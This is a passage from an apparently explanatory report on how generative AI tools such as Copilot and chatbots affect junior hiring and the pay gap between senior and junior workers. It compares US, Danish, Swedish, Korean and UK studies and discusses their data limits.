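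Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in total technical headcount, as one would expect so soon after a modest fall in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. They estimated that headcount fell by 1.6%, which was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

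The same calculation gives a larger number for firms that bought Copilot because of the review. A firm that hires 39 people a quarter instead of 55 makes 64 fewer hires in a year, equal to about 8% of its technical staff. Dividing the 1.6% by the increase in adoption also gives about 8%. That result is as uncertain as the 1.6%, but it means that the unchanged headcount in the study does not show that adopters' workforces stayed the same size.

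### Juniors who mostly write code

To find out which hires disappeared, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining or fixing code, based on LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality-assurance engineers, who test software. It was below 20% for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers.

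Hiring fell for juniors in code-heavy roles. It did not fall more in code-heavy roles overall, or more for juniors than for experienced staff across all technical roles. A year after the review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four code-heavy roles and positive in all four others, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. The difference is highly significant, and a general hiring freeze would not easily produce it, because a freeze should also reduce hiring of junior cybersecurity and systems engineers.

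For junior software engineers, the division gives a fall of about 40% at firms that bought Copilot because of a review, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. For experienced software engineers, the estimate is a fall of 15%, but the interval includes both a halving and a rise of more than 50%. The study therefore provides good evidence that juniors fared worse, but little evidence about how experienced engineers fared.

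Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this to 52%. Some beginners could still be hired, but more of them would have to start in work such as running servers or securing networks.

This study uses Revelio's seniority levels. The "junior" software engineers at these firms had finished their bachelor's degrees 4.8 years earlier on average, compared with 8.7 years for experienced ones, and many were older than the 22- to 25-year-olds in the Stanford payroll study. So the results suggest that Copilot also reduced openings for people with a few years' experience, but they cannot show whether new graduates did worse than the rest of the junior group.

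### Why a tool that helps beginners can reduce demand for them

In experiments, AI tools often raise the output of inexperienced workers the most, yet a firm that adopts the tools may still hire fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with the task framework. An experiment gives everyone the same task and measures how much faster they finish it. In a firm, juniors and seniors do different tasks, and AI can take over some of the juniors' tasks completely. On the tasks juniors keep, working faster means the firm needs fewer of them, unless it finds enough extra work to keep everyone busy. Juniors gain only if AI lets them take on work that seniors used to do.

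Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this last effect in job advertisements and did not find it. At firms that adopted AI tools, tasks that had appeared mostly in senior advertisements before ChatGPT did not become more common in junior ones.

Raymond and Dillon add that a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can describe a small piece of code, hand it over and check the result, whether a person or a machine writes it. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from designing the system, coordinating with other teams and answering for what goes wrong. Copilot may also save experienced engineers time, but they may spend it writing code they used to delegate to juniors or checking the tool's output.

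### A higher bar for experienced engineers

Firms also hired more experienced and better educated people into jobs for experienced software engineers. Three to four quarters after the review, new recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree than recruits at firms still waiting for theirs, and they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. External hiring fell by about 13%, while the number of posts that firms filled internally did not change detectably. The junior engineers that firms still hired were no better qualified than before.

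A surplus of experienced applicants cannot easily explain this result, because the firms in the comparison group were hiring in the same market. Raymond and Dillon think that people who know a firm's systems or have deeper training are better at directing AI tools and judging their output. Their education figures come from incomplete profiles, though. Between a third and a half of the records lack the degree level, and about half lack the degree date.

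### Tests for other causes

The main threat to the method is that contract reviews might affect hiring for reasons unrelated to Copilot. For example, a company might review its software contracts and set its hiring budget at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before companies could buy Copilot, and found no significant fall in hiring.

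This placebo test is limited because it can follow firms for only two quarters after the pretend review, and the real effect appears mostly in the third and fourth. In the second quarter, technical hiring was about 3% lower after the pretend reviews and about 5% lower after the real ones, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The gradual fall after the real reviews is better evidence against annual budgets as the cause, since a new budget should change hiring at once.

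The study also looked at the hiring of accountants, whom almost all of the firms employ. If the reviews had coincided with a general freeze on office jobs, or with the purchase of AI tools for the whole company, the firms should have hired fewer accountants too. The estimated change was a rise of about 4%, which was not statistically significant. GitHub's sales staff sold no AI product other than Copilot, so the firms are less likely to have bought other AI tools at the reviews without the researchers knowing.

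A third possibility was that Copilot helped firms move work abroad, since an AI assistant can help distant teams understand a company's systems and overcome language barriers. About 58% of the firms already had technical staff in India. Four quarters after the review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in firms' home countries. This is at most weak evidence against offshoring, because the estimate for India is so imprecise that a rise or fall of a third would also fit the data.

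### Copilot's share of the slump

Technical hiring at the firms in the sample fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of this drop Copilot could explain under different assumptions about which firms the estimates apply to.

| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm and quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm responds like the average reviewed firm | 1.7 | 10% |
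| Only firms that a review persuaded to buy Copilot cut hiring | 3.1 | 19% |
| All adopters cut hiring as much as the persuaded firms did | 8.1 | 51% |

The finding that a general contraction explains at least half of the fall comes from the last row. The true share could be less than half, because eager adopters may have cut hiring by more than the persuaded firms did. That share also includes every cause except Copilot, such as interest rates, overhiring, staff using ChatGPT on their own and managers waiting to see what AI will do. AI's total share could therefore be larger than Copilot's, but it could equally be nearer the 10% or 19%. The underlying estimates have wide intervals, which affect every row.

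### How far the result travels

The study covers only Copilot at an early stage, when it mainly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. The data end in June 2025, and most of the reviews took place in 2023, so the estimates describe roughly the first year after a firm had the chance to buy Copilot. The study can't show whether coding agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic began selling to companies in August 2025, will cut junior hiring further, start to affect experienced engineers, or make software cheap enough for firms to take on many more projects and hire again.

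It also cannot separate the effect of Copilot itself from the effect of managers' hopes for it. If firms cut junior hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered, they may later reverse the cuts. Hosseini and Lichtinger make the same point about their own result.

The firms were large and old, with 8,284 employees and 47 years of history on average. A start-up that can build twice as much software with the same staff may respond by growing. Even for large firms, the results do not show the total effect on jobs across the economy. A graduate whom a bank did not hire may have found a job at a smaller company, in which case fewer jobs disappeared than the estimates suggest. But if adopters took customers from their competitors, those competitors may have cut jobs that the study does not attribute to Copilot. Evidence from other countries also differs. The effects of AI on workers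 in Denmark were below 1%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

Both studies take their employment figures from Revelio Labs, so they share its errors. Revelio uses LinkedIn profiles, which people sometimes update months after changing jobs, or not at all. There were also errors in linking GitHub's customers to Revelio's firms. A reviewer checked 100 of the automatic matches and found that 17 were wrong. Such mistakes probably obscure the effect of Copilot more than they create a false one, because they should be about as common among firms with early reviews as among those with late ones.

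Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Raymond has held a Microsoft fellowship. It is not obvious which result Microsoft would prefer. Evidence that Copilot saves labour could help sell it to executives, while evidence that it makes it harder for young engineers to get hired could embarrass the company with the developers who use it. A more practical problem is that outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis without GitHub's permission, because the contract dates and licence records belong to GitHub. But they could apply the same method elsewhere, since many software companies sell AI products through contracts with fixed review dates.

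## Why do some studies find a small effect or none?

Most studies that found little or no effect of AI on employment looked at workers of all ages, and the Stanford payroll study found no widespread job losses in that group either. The findings conflict mainly on young workers, partly because many surveys include too few of them to detect a fall of the size seen in the payroll data. A Danish study is harder to reconcile with the American results. It compares workplaces that adopted AI with workplaces that did not, and young people's share of jobs changed by about the same amount in both.

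### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks whether Americans are moving between kinds of jobs faster than usual. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues published their first results in October 2025, covering the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found a broadly stable labour market.

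The Yale Budget Lab study's main measure is a dissimilarity index. It adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, counting rises and falls alike, and halves the total. If clerks go from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses go from 5% to 7% and nothing else changes, the index is 2%. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the mix of occupations is changing faster than in the past, but not by much, and that the faster change began before AI was in wide use at work.

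The team also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI have hardly changed, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived*. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either. The lab's later work similarly found that people from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

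An index that covers all workers barely shows a change among the young. If people aged 22 to 25 are 9% of workers, and 57% of them are in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as in the payroll data, then exposed young workers are about 5% of the total. If 11% of them moved to less exposed jobs over three and a half years, the index would rise by about 0.6 points, which ordinary movement between jobs could easily hide. So the Budget Lab's findings are good evidence against mass job losses but weak evidence about beginners.

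The check on unemployed people can also miss graduates who never find a first job in their field. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas note in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that the government's household survey lists unemployed people under their last occupation. If a computer science graduate who used to work in a café never finds a programming job, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker.

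Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had earlier found little effect. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) lists four papers that used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey: his own, the Budget Lab's, one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag and one by Dominski and Lee. All four found at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs. In October 2025 he still thought that AI's effect on total employment was small. The payroll records changed his mind only about entry-level workers, and he told the journalist Derek Thompson that the records' main advantage was precision (Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*).

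Average earnings can also hide a fall in junior hiring. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared highly exposed occupations with a weighted mix of others, a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. Earnings in the exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for these workers. But average earnings also rise when firms stop hiring beginners, because the average then includes fewer low-paid people.

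### How small a fall can a survey detect?

Suppose a survey includes 400 young workers in some occupation. Another random survey of the same size would have included a few more or a few fewer. The typical difference, called the standard error, is the square root of the count, which is 20 people, or 5%.

Researchers measure a change by comparing counts from two dates, and each count has its own error. If each standard error is 5%, the standard error of the change is about √(5² + 5²) = 7.1%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 percentage points either way. If the survey showed an 11% fall, the true change could be anything from a 25% fall to a 3% rise.

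The table shows how the margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, and how often a survey would find a statistically significant change if the true fall were 11%.

| Young workers in the sample at each date | Margin on the change | Chance of detecting a true 11% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±28% | 12% |
| 400 | ±14% | 34% |
| 1,600 | ±7% | 88% |
| 10,000 | ±3% | almost certain |

With 400 young workers, about two in three surveys would miss the fall. Few occupations would have that many, because perhaps 4,500 of the monthly survey's 50,000 employed people are in their early twenties, and they are spread over hundreds of occupations. The actual margins of error are also wider than those in the table, because the survey samples people in clusters and gives some answers more weight than others. Pooling several months helps less than it seems to, because the survey interviews the same households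 repeatedly.

A null result from a small, noisy sample can't count as evidence that AI had no effect. The payroll study doesn't have this problem with noise, since it includes at least 250,000 young workers a month, but even a sample that large can be unrepresentative.

### The Dallas Fed's estimate

Atkinson and Yamco used the household survey but reduced the noise by averaging over twelve months and sorting occupations into only three exposure groups. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the most exposed group's share of employment fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. The shares of the other groups, young and old, rose or stayed about the same.

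The effect on national unemployment is tiny. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, and those missing from the exposed jobs are 0.9% of that group, or 0.08% of the whole labour force. Even if all of them had become unemployed, the US unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage point higher. The actual effect of the measured fall is smaller, because some of these people took other jobs or stayed in education.

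The effect could matter more for young people. On the same assumption, the 0.9 points would account for up to a third of the 2.7-point rise in their unemployment rate between spring 2023 and December 2025.

The decline occurred among people entering the labour force, such as new graduates, and layoffs did not cause it. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed, and those already unemployed found work at much the same rate as other groups. But new entrants' chance of finding a highly exposed job within the first month, instead of becoming unemployed, has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the equivalent rate for the least exposed jobs held steady. Atkinson and Yamco did not see this pattern in earlier business cycles, though they warn that something related to exposure, such as education, could be the real cause.

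Some researchers do find that exposure makes a difference to people already in the labour market. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the same household survey with government data on vacancies. They found that rates of finding a job and of switching jobs had fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others since language models appeared. They grouped workers by AI adoption as well as exposure, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of studies that found no difference.

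### Government records of employers

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the employer records that Meng and Chen used, are much less noisy than a household survey. They give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, ranked combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI.

In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. The main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately. The 12% fall is close to the payroll study's 11%, although Tucker used different data and ranked industries instead of occupations. The fall is therefore unlikely to be limited to one payroll company's clients. It also appeared in most sectors of the economy.

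The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while fewer people are hired, because it divides hires by the number of people employed. If an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 300 a year, its rate is 30%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 264, the rate is still 30%, but 36 fewer people get a job each year.

These records are better evidence that young people's employment fell than that AI caused it. Tucker found some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that higher interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Meng and Chen found that earlier recessions left similar gaps.

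### Large firms and the ADP sample

Noise cannot explain every difference between the payroll study and national surveys. In the American Community Survey, which is much larger than the monthly survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 is at most 5.5 percentage points even allowing for the margin of error, less than half the payroll study's 13.2.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues investigated why the survey produced a smaller estimate of the gap than the payroll data. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, like those in the payroll data, barely changed the estimate. Removing the weights that the Census Bureau uses to scale its sample up to the whole population had a larger effect. It raised the central estimate from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which was still far below the payroll figure.

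Much of the remaining difference probably comes from which employers use ADP. Its sample leans towards large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and has too many manufacturers and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. If large firms turn graduates away and small new companies hire them, the payroll data show a loss where a national survey shows none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that opened or closed during the period, but those firms were still ADP clients. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to have small, senior teams, so they may have few openings for beginners.

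The payroll data and the survey differ most in education, health and public administration. There, young workers in the most exposed jobs did 7.4 points worse than those in the least exposed jobs in the payroll data, but 24.5 points better in the survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but that agreement is less certain than it looks because the survey's margin there runs from 7.2 to 35.3 points.

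Chandar thinks that whether AI reduced hiring at the firms in the payroll sample matters more than how well the sample represents the country. If AI did, he argues, the effect would already reach tens of thousands of firms and millions of workers.

### Danish workplaces that took up chatbots

Exposure scores do not show whether an employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They worked with the national statistics office to survey Danes in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. Each time, they invited 115,000 people and about 25,000 answered. The 2024 answers covered 7,000 workplaces. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

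By late 2024, employers were encouraging 43% of workers in these occupations to use chatbots. Observable differences between firms explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so similar employers often made different choices. This makes the comparison fairer than those in American studies of adopters usually are, because US adopters were larger and had been growing faster than non-adopters.

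Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% did so daily. Where employers did none of this, 41% had used one at work and 7% did so daily.

Total hours worked changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encouraged AI use as elsewhere, and so did early-career workers' share of employment. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% on hours and a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share. Young people's employment did fall in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer support, but the employers that encouraged AI use were not driving the fall.

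Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that chatbots could explain less than a quarter of the fall in early-career workers' share of employment. That share, initially about 8%, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If it had fallen by the full 0.33 points at all of the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the total fall would be 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points.

A loss of 0.33 percentage points from a share of 8% is about 4% of a workplace's early-career jobs. A decline like the 9% that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters should therefore have been visible in the Danish data. It is less clear that the Danish results conflict with the Copilot study, which covered technical staff. Software developers are only one of the 11 Danish occupations, and the estimates for single occupations have wide margins of error.

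Chatbot users' pay did not change noticeably either. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT. The records did show that users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, particularly in IT support and office work. This suggests that the method could detect an effect where there was one.

The survey also suggests why employers could adopt AI without cutting staff. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with a chatbot initiative had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting AI tools into a team's work. Teachers reported new work detecting homework that pupils had written with AI.

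### Exposure or adoption

The Danish comparison would miss any effect that was the same for adopters and non-adopters. Suppose managers everywhere read about ChatGPT in 2023 and stopped hiring graduates while they waited to see what it could do. Employment of young people would fall by the same amount at both kinds of workplace, and the comparison would show no effect. A study based on jobs' exposure to AI would pick up this effect, but it would also pick up every other shock to the same jobs.

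Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem and argue that effects on non-adopters must be small, partly because 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. That is reassuring about people with jobs, but the 2024 survey covered only people already working in one of the 11 occupations in June of that year. It therefore left out graduates who had not found work.

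Researchers also define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger count firms that were recruiting people to build AI into their systems, and Raymond and Dillon count firms that had bought a coding tool for their developers. The Danish economists count employers whose staff say the employer encourages them to use chatbots, and that encouragement may be no more than an email from management. But the economists found no fall in young people's jobs even where employers also supplied chatbots and training, so weak adoption cannot be the whole explanation.

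### Labour law and who bears the cost

Denmark's labour law probably doesn't explain the difference, because hiring and firing cost about as little there as in the United States, and most workers in the surveyed occupations negotiate with their employers every year.

In some other countries, laws and customs that protect longer-serving staff may make job cuts fall mainly on beginners. Swedish employers who reduce staff must generally dismiss the most recent recruits first. Lodefalk and colleagues found that in Sweden, as in the United States, employment in the most exposed occupations fell among young people and held up among older workers. Rules like Sweden's would produce some of that pattern in any downturn, but they cannot be its main cause everywhere, because most American employers can dismiss staff of any age at will.

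South Korea's large technology companies used to recruit new graduates in cohorts through open competitions. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior*, report that the leading companies have stopped doing this for junior software engineers and now hire experienced people as needed. Advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions. The country's central bank argues that wages there adjust slowly, so technological change hurts people trying to enter the labour market rather than those who already have jobs.

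South Korea's figures are dramatic, but they do little to isolate the effect of AI. The 43% figure covers IT jobs at every level, and the 4.4% entry-level share has no earlier figure to show how far it has fallen. Large Korean employers had begun to abandon cohort recruitment before generative AI, as Hyundai Motor did in 2019. Yu and Moon, whose research consists of 14 interviews, acknowledge that a causal link is hard to establish.

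Evidence from the United Kingdom is closer to the American payroll study. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, analysed millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, comparing firms and occupations by their exposure to AI. According to the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), employment and pay fell most at high-paying firms and in professional occupations after ChatGPT's release, while lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected. Chandar describes the drop in entry-level hiring at exposed British firms as significant. Like the payroll study, this one measures exposure rather than adoption, so other shocks to office work could have contributed.

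### The months each study covers

The Danish records end in December 2024, Tucker's estimates in mid-2025 and the Dallas Fed's in September 2025, but the payroll study runs to June 2026. In the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers averaged 13.2 points in 2024 and had reached about 20 points by mid-2026. A study that stopped at the end of 2024 could therefore have found only about two-thirds of the mid-2026 gap.

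The dates do not explain the disagreement about the early years, however. Tucker found that hiring of young Americans fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations fell during the same period. If employers' use of chatbots had caused these early losses, the losses should have been larger at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but they were not. The remaining explanations are that the causes were unrelated to AI, or that managers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. The Danish results cannot rule out a larger effect from coding agents, which came into wide use only after the records end.

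## Is AI raising the pay of senior workers relative to juniors?

In the United States, the pay gap between senior and junior workers seems to have widened slightly, as would be expected if firms want fewer beginners and just as many experienced people. Advertised pay has risen faster for senior software developers than for entry-level ones. Two wage studies also imply a wider gap in occupations exposed to AI, where beginners have fallen behind and experienced workers have gained little or nothing. But the Stanford payroll study, which uses records of what firms actually pay, found hardly any change in base pay.

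### Why experience might become more valuable

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI supplies the codified knowledge that beginners rely on, but not the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. If a firm needs both kinds, AI makes tacit knowledge relatively scarce, so the pay of workers who have it should rise.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) turns this idea into a model. A worker's output depends on codified knowledge, Z, and tacit knowledge, T. Codified knowledge is what the worker learned in education, E, plus what the machine supplies, M, so Z = E + M. Pay is proportional to output. One formula that fits the model is output = 2ZT / (Z + T), where neither kind of knowledge is worth much without the other. The table applies this formula to three invented workers, with AI supplying ten units of codified knowledge to each.

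| Worker | Own codified knowledge (E) | Tacit knowledge (T) | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, less education | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Beginner, more education | 10 | 5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Experienced, more education | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

AI raises everyone's output in this example. The better-educated beginner's advantage over the other beginner shrinks from 8% to 2%, because both can now use the same AI. The experienced worker's advantage over the equally educated beginner grows from 50% to 67%.

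In the model, the value of education falls regardless of how well codified and tacit knowledge can substitute for each other. The value of experience rises only if the two are complements and AI supplies codified knowledge. If AI instead added ten units of tacit knowledge to each worker, the experienced worker's advantage would shrink from 50% to 11%. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume something close to this in their own model, and this assumption would fit the experiments in which AI tools help beginners most.

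Levy Yeyati and colleagues also consider that some of what experienced people know concerns particular tools and routines, and loses value when the routines change. A developer who spent twenty years memorising the quirks of one programming language may find that AI can supply the same knowledge. People late in their careers have more of this knowledge, so the paper's economic model predicts that AI makes experience more valuable early in a career and may make it less valuable later.

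### Advertised pay for software developers

The Burning Glass Institute's report with Girls Who Code gives the clearest figures for technology workers. Lichtenberg quotes its medians for advertised pay.

| US software developers | Early 2022 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $137,000 | $173,000 | +26% |
| Entry-level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 | +20% |
| Senior pay divided by entry-level pay | 1.44 | 1.52 | +5% |

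Pay rose for both groups, even after inflation of roughly 15%, and it rose more for senior developers. However, the ratio of senior to entry-level pay depends heavily on the date chosen. Entry-level pay peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025 and then slipped. If senior pay had already reached $173,000 by then, the ratio was about 1.47, and two-thirds of the widening since 2022 happened in the few months after that peak.

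The mix of advertisements has also changed. California and Washington began requiring employers to state pay in job advertisements in January 2023, which probably added many well-paid technology jobs to the later figures. Employers also now ask more often for ten or more years of experience, so the typical senior advertisement may call for more experience than it did in 2022. In that case, advertised senior pay could rise even if employers offered the same money for a given amount of experience.

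Other figures for new graduates don't suggest a collapse in junior pay either. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 150 organisations by the National Association of Colleges and Employers. Employers expected to pay computer science graduates of 2026 a starting salary of $81,535, nearly 7% more than a year earlier. This figure covers only graduates who get jobs, so it can rise even if fewer graduates are hired.

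### How losing juniors raises average pay

A team's average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. For example, if a team has four juniors and six seniors, all earning the advertised medians for 2026, and two juniors leave without being replaced, the average rises because seniors now make up a larger share of the team.

| Team | Juniors at $114,000 | Seniors at $173,000 | Total pay | Average pay |
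|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | $1,494,000 | $149,400 |
| After | 2 | 6 | $1,266,000 | $158,250 |

The average rises by 5.9% only because the firm stopped hiring beginners. A researcher who saw just the averages might wrongly conclude that AI had made these workers more valuable.

The mix of engineers has shifted this way at real firms, though less sharply. Pave, a compensation-data company that tracks more than 9,000 companies, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) that the entry-level share of software engineers fell from 22.9% in late 2023 to 16.7% in the third quarter of 2025, while the senior share rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. If entry-level and senior engineers earn the advertised medians and everyone else earns the midpoint between them, this shift alone would raise average pay by about 1.8%, which is at least as large as many of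 the wage effects that economists attribute to AI.

Comparing seniors with juniors directly avoids this problem, but the people inside each group can change too. Suppose a firm has three juniors earning $100,000, $110,000 and $132,000, an average of $114,000. If it becomes choosier and would no longer hire the first, the average rises to $121,000 and, with senior pay unchanged, the ratio of senior to junior pay falls from 1.52 to 1.43. The gap seems to narrow even though the job market for juniors has worsened. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that bought Copilot also became choosier about experienced engineers, which widens the measured gap.

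### Occupations where experience pays

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examined whether AI affects wages differently in occupations that reward experience. He used government pay estimates for 205 occupations to calculate each one's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers earn more than entry-level workers. The median premium is 40%. The premium is below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists.

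Across all 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since autumn 2022. He found one only when he let the effect of exposure vary with the experience premium. At a premium of zero, annual wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure. At the median premium the difference was −0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and at the 90th percentile it was +0.2 points. In his linear model, the effect of exposure turns positive at a premium of roughly 50%.

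This fits the theory, since a low premium suggests that experienced workers have little tacit knowledge to protect them. But the effect is small, as an extra 0.2 points a year adds up to about 0.7% over three and a half years.

Davis's result also can't show that senior pay rose relative to junior pay, because he measured the wage growth of whole occupations. Losing juniors raises average pay most in occupations with a high experience premium. If firms stopped hiring junior credit analysts and changed nobody's salary, the average pay of credit analysts would rise sharply, whereas doing the same with cooks would hardly move the average. The same problem affects his industry figures, though probably less. Average weekly wages in computer systems design rose by 16.7% from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment in the industry fell by 5%. A modest change in the mix of staff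 probably explains only a small part of that 16.7%.

### What another year of experience is worth

Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using data on individual workers: 655,919 wage reports from the government's household survey, covering 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes lawyers, financial managers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers. For each group they estimated how much more a worker earns for each additional year of education and of experience. They then applied difference-in-differences to those returns rather than to wages.

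One estimate is that the value of a year of education in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group. Before ChatGPT, each year of education added 7.5 log points to pay in these occupations, so the value of a four-year degree has fallen from about 30 log points to about 28.

The value of another year of experience changed differently at different ages. Experience here means the number of years since a person probably left education. The last column below adds up the estimates to show how the pay advantage over someone with no experience has changed.

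| Years of experience | Change in the value of one more year, in log points | Implied change in the advantage over a newcomer, in log points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +0.23 | +1.3 |
| 15 | close to 0 | +2.7 |
| 18 | 0 | +2.8 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 |

Experienced workers' pay advantage over newcomers has grown since ChatGPT's release. The increase peaks at about 2.8 log points for workers with 18 years' experience. It gets smaller with each further year, and on these figures it would disappear after about 36 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the change as favouring less experienced workers, since a year of practice now earns them more. But someone who has just started has no experience to be rewarded for, and the gap between that person and a colleague with ten years' experience has widened.

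The total change is modest. Before ChatGPT, a worker with 25 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned 26.8 log points more than one with five years, and the estimated change adds about one log point to that gap.

The estimates also imply that experienced workers did not gain in absolute terms. A graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3.2 log points less than if their pay had followed the comparison group's. For a graduate newcomer, the implied loss is nearly 6 log points. These losses are less reliable than the change in the gap between senior and junior pay, because employers of waiters and truck drivers raised pay quickly when they were short of staff after the pandemic, which makes any office job look worse by comparison.

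Several tests support the basic pattern. It did not appear when the economists used January 2020 as a false date for the shock, and it remained when they left out computer occupations. However, the turning point depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With more flexible curves, the effect is close to zero at 25 years and becomes clearly negative only after 30 to 35 years. The early gain is also much weaker with Eloundou's exposure scores, which most of the employment studies use, but the lower return to education remains.

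Selection is a problem here too. If firms now hire only the strongest young applicants in exposed jobs, those hired may earn more after a few years because they are better workers, not because experience has become more valuable. The survey also measures high pay poorly, and high earners matter most for technology firms. Until April 2023 it recorded no weekly pay above $2,884.61, about $150,000 a year, and a different limit applies now. In exposed occupations, 11.5% of wage reports hit a limit, and the economists had to estimate how much those workers earned. A senior developer earning the advertised median of $173,000 would be one of them.

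Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on average earnings in Denmark. Levy Yeyati and colleagues consider their own results compatible with this, since gains and losses at different career stages can cancel out. That may be true of the gap between senior and junior pay, but a 3% loss for mid-career graduates is too large to be consistent with the Danish data. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare exposed occupations with others, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbot users with non-users.

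### Starting pay and base pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found the largest effects on pay at hiring. They studied office-based industries such as information, finance and professional services, and compared occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th. In the more exposed occupations, median hourly wages in official statistics were 4.9% lower by 2025 than they would have been at the lower level of exposure. By 2026, advertised pay was 8.7% lower and starting pay 10.8% lower. They detected no change in employment.

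Starting pay fell most in junior jobs. By 2026 the difference was 7.5% for junior jobs, 3.2% for mid-level jobs and 1.8% for senior jobs, though the senior figure could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the ratio of senior to junior starting pay rose by about 6%, close to the 5% rise in developers' advertised pay.

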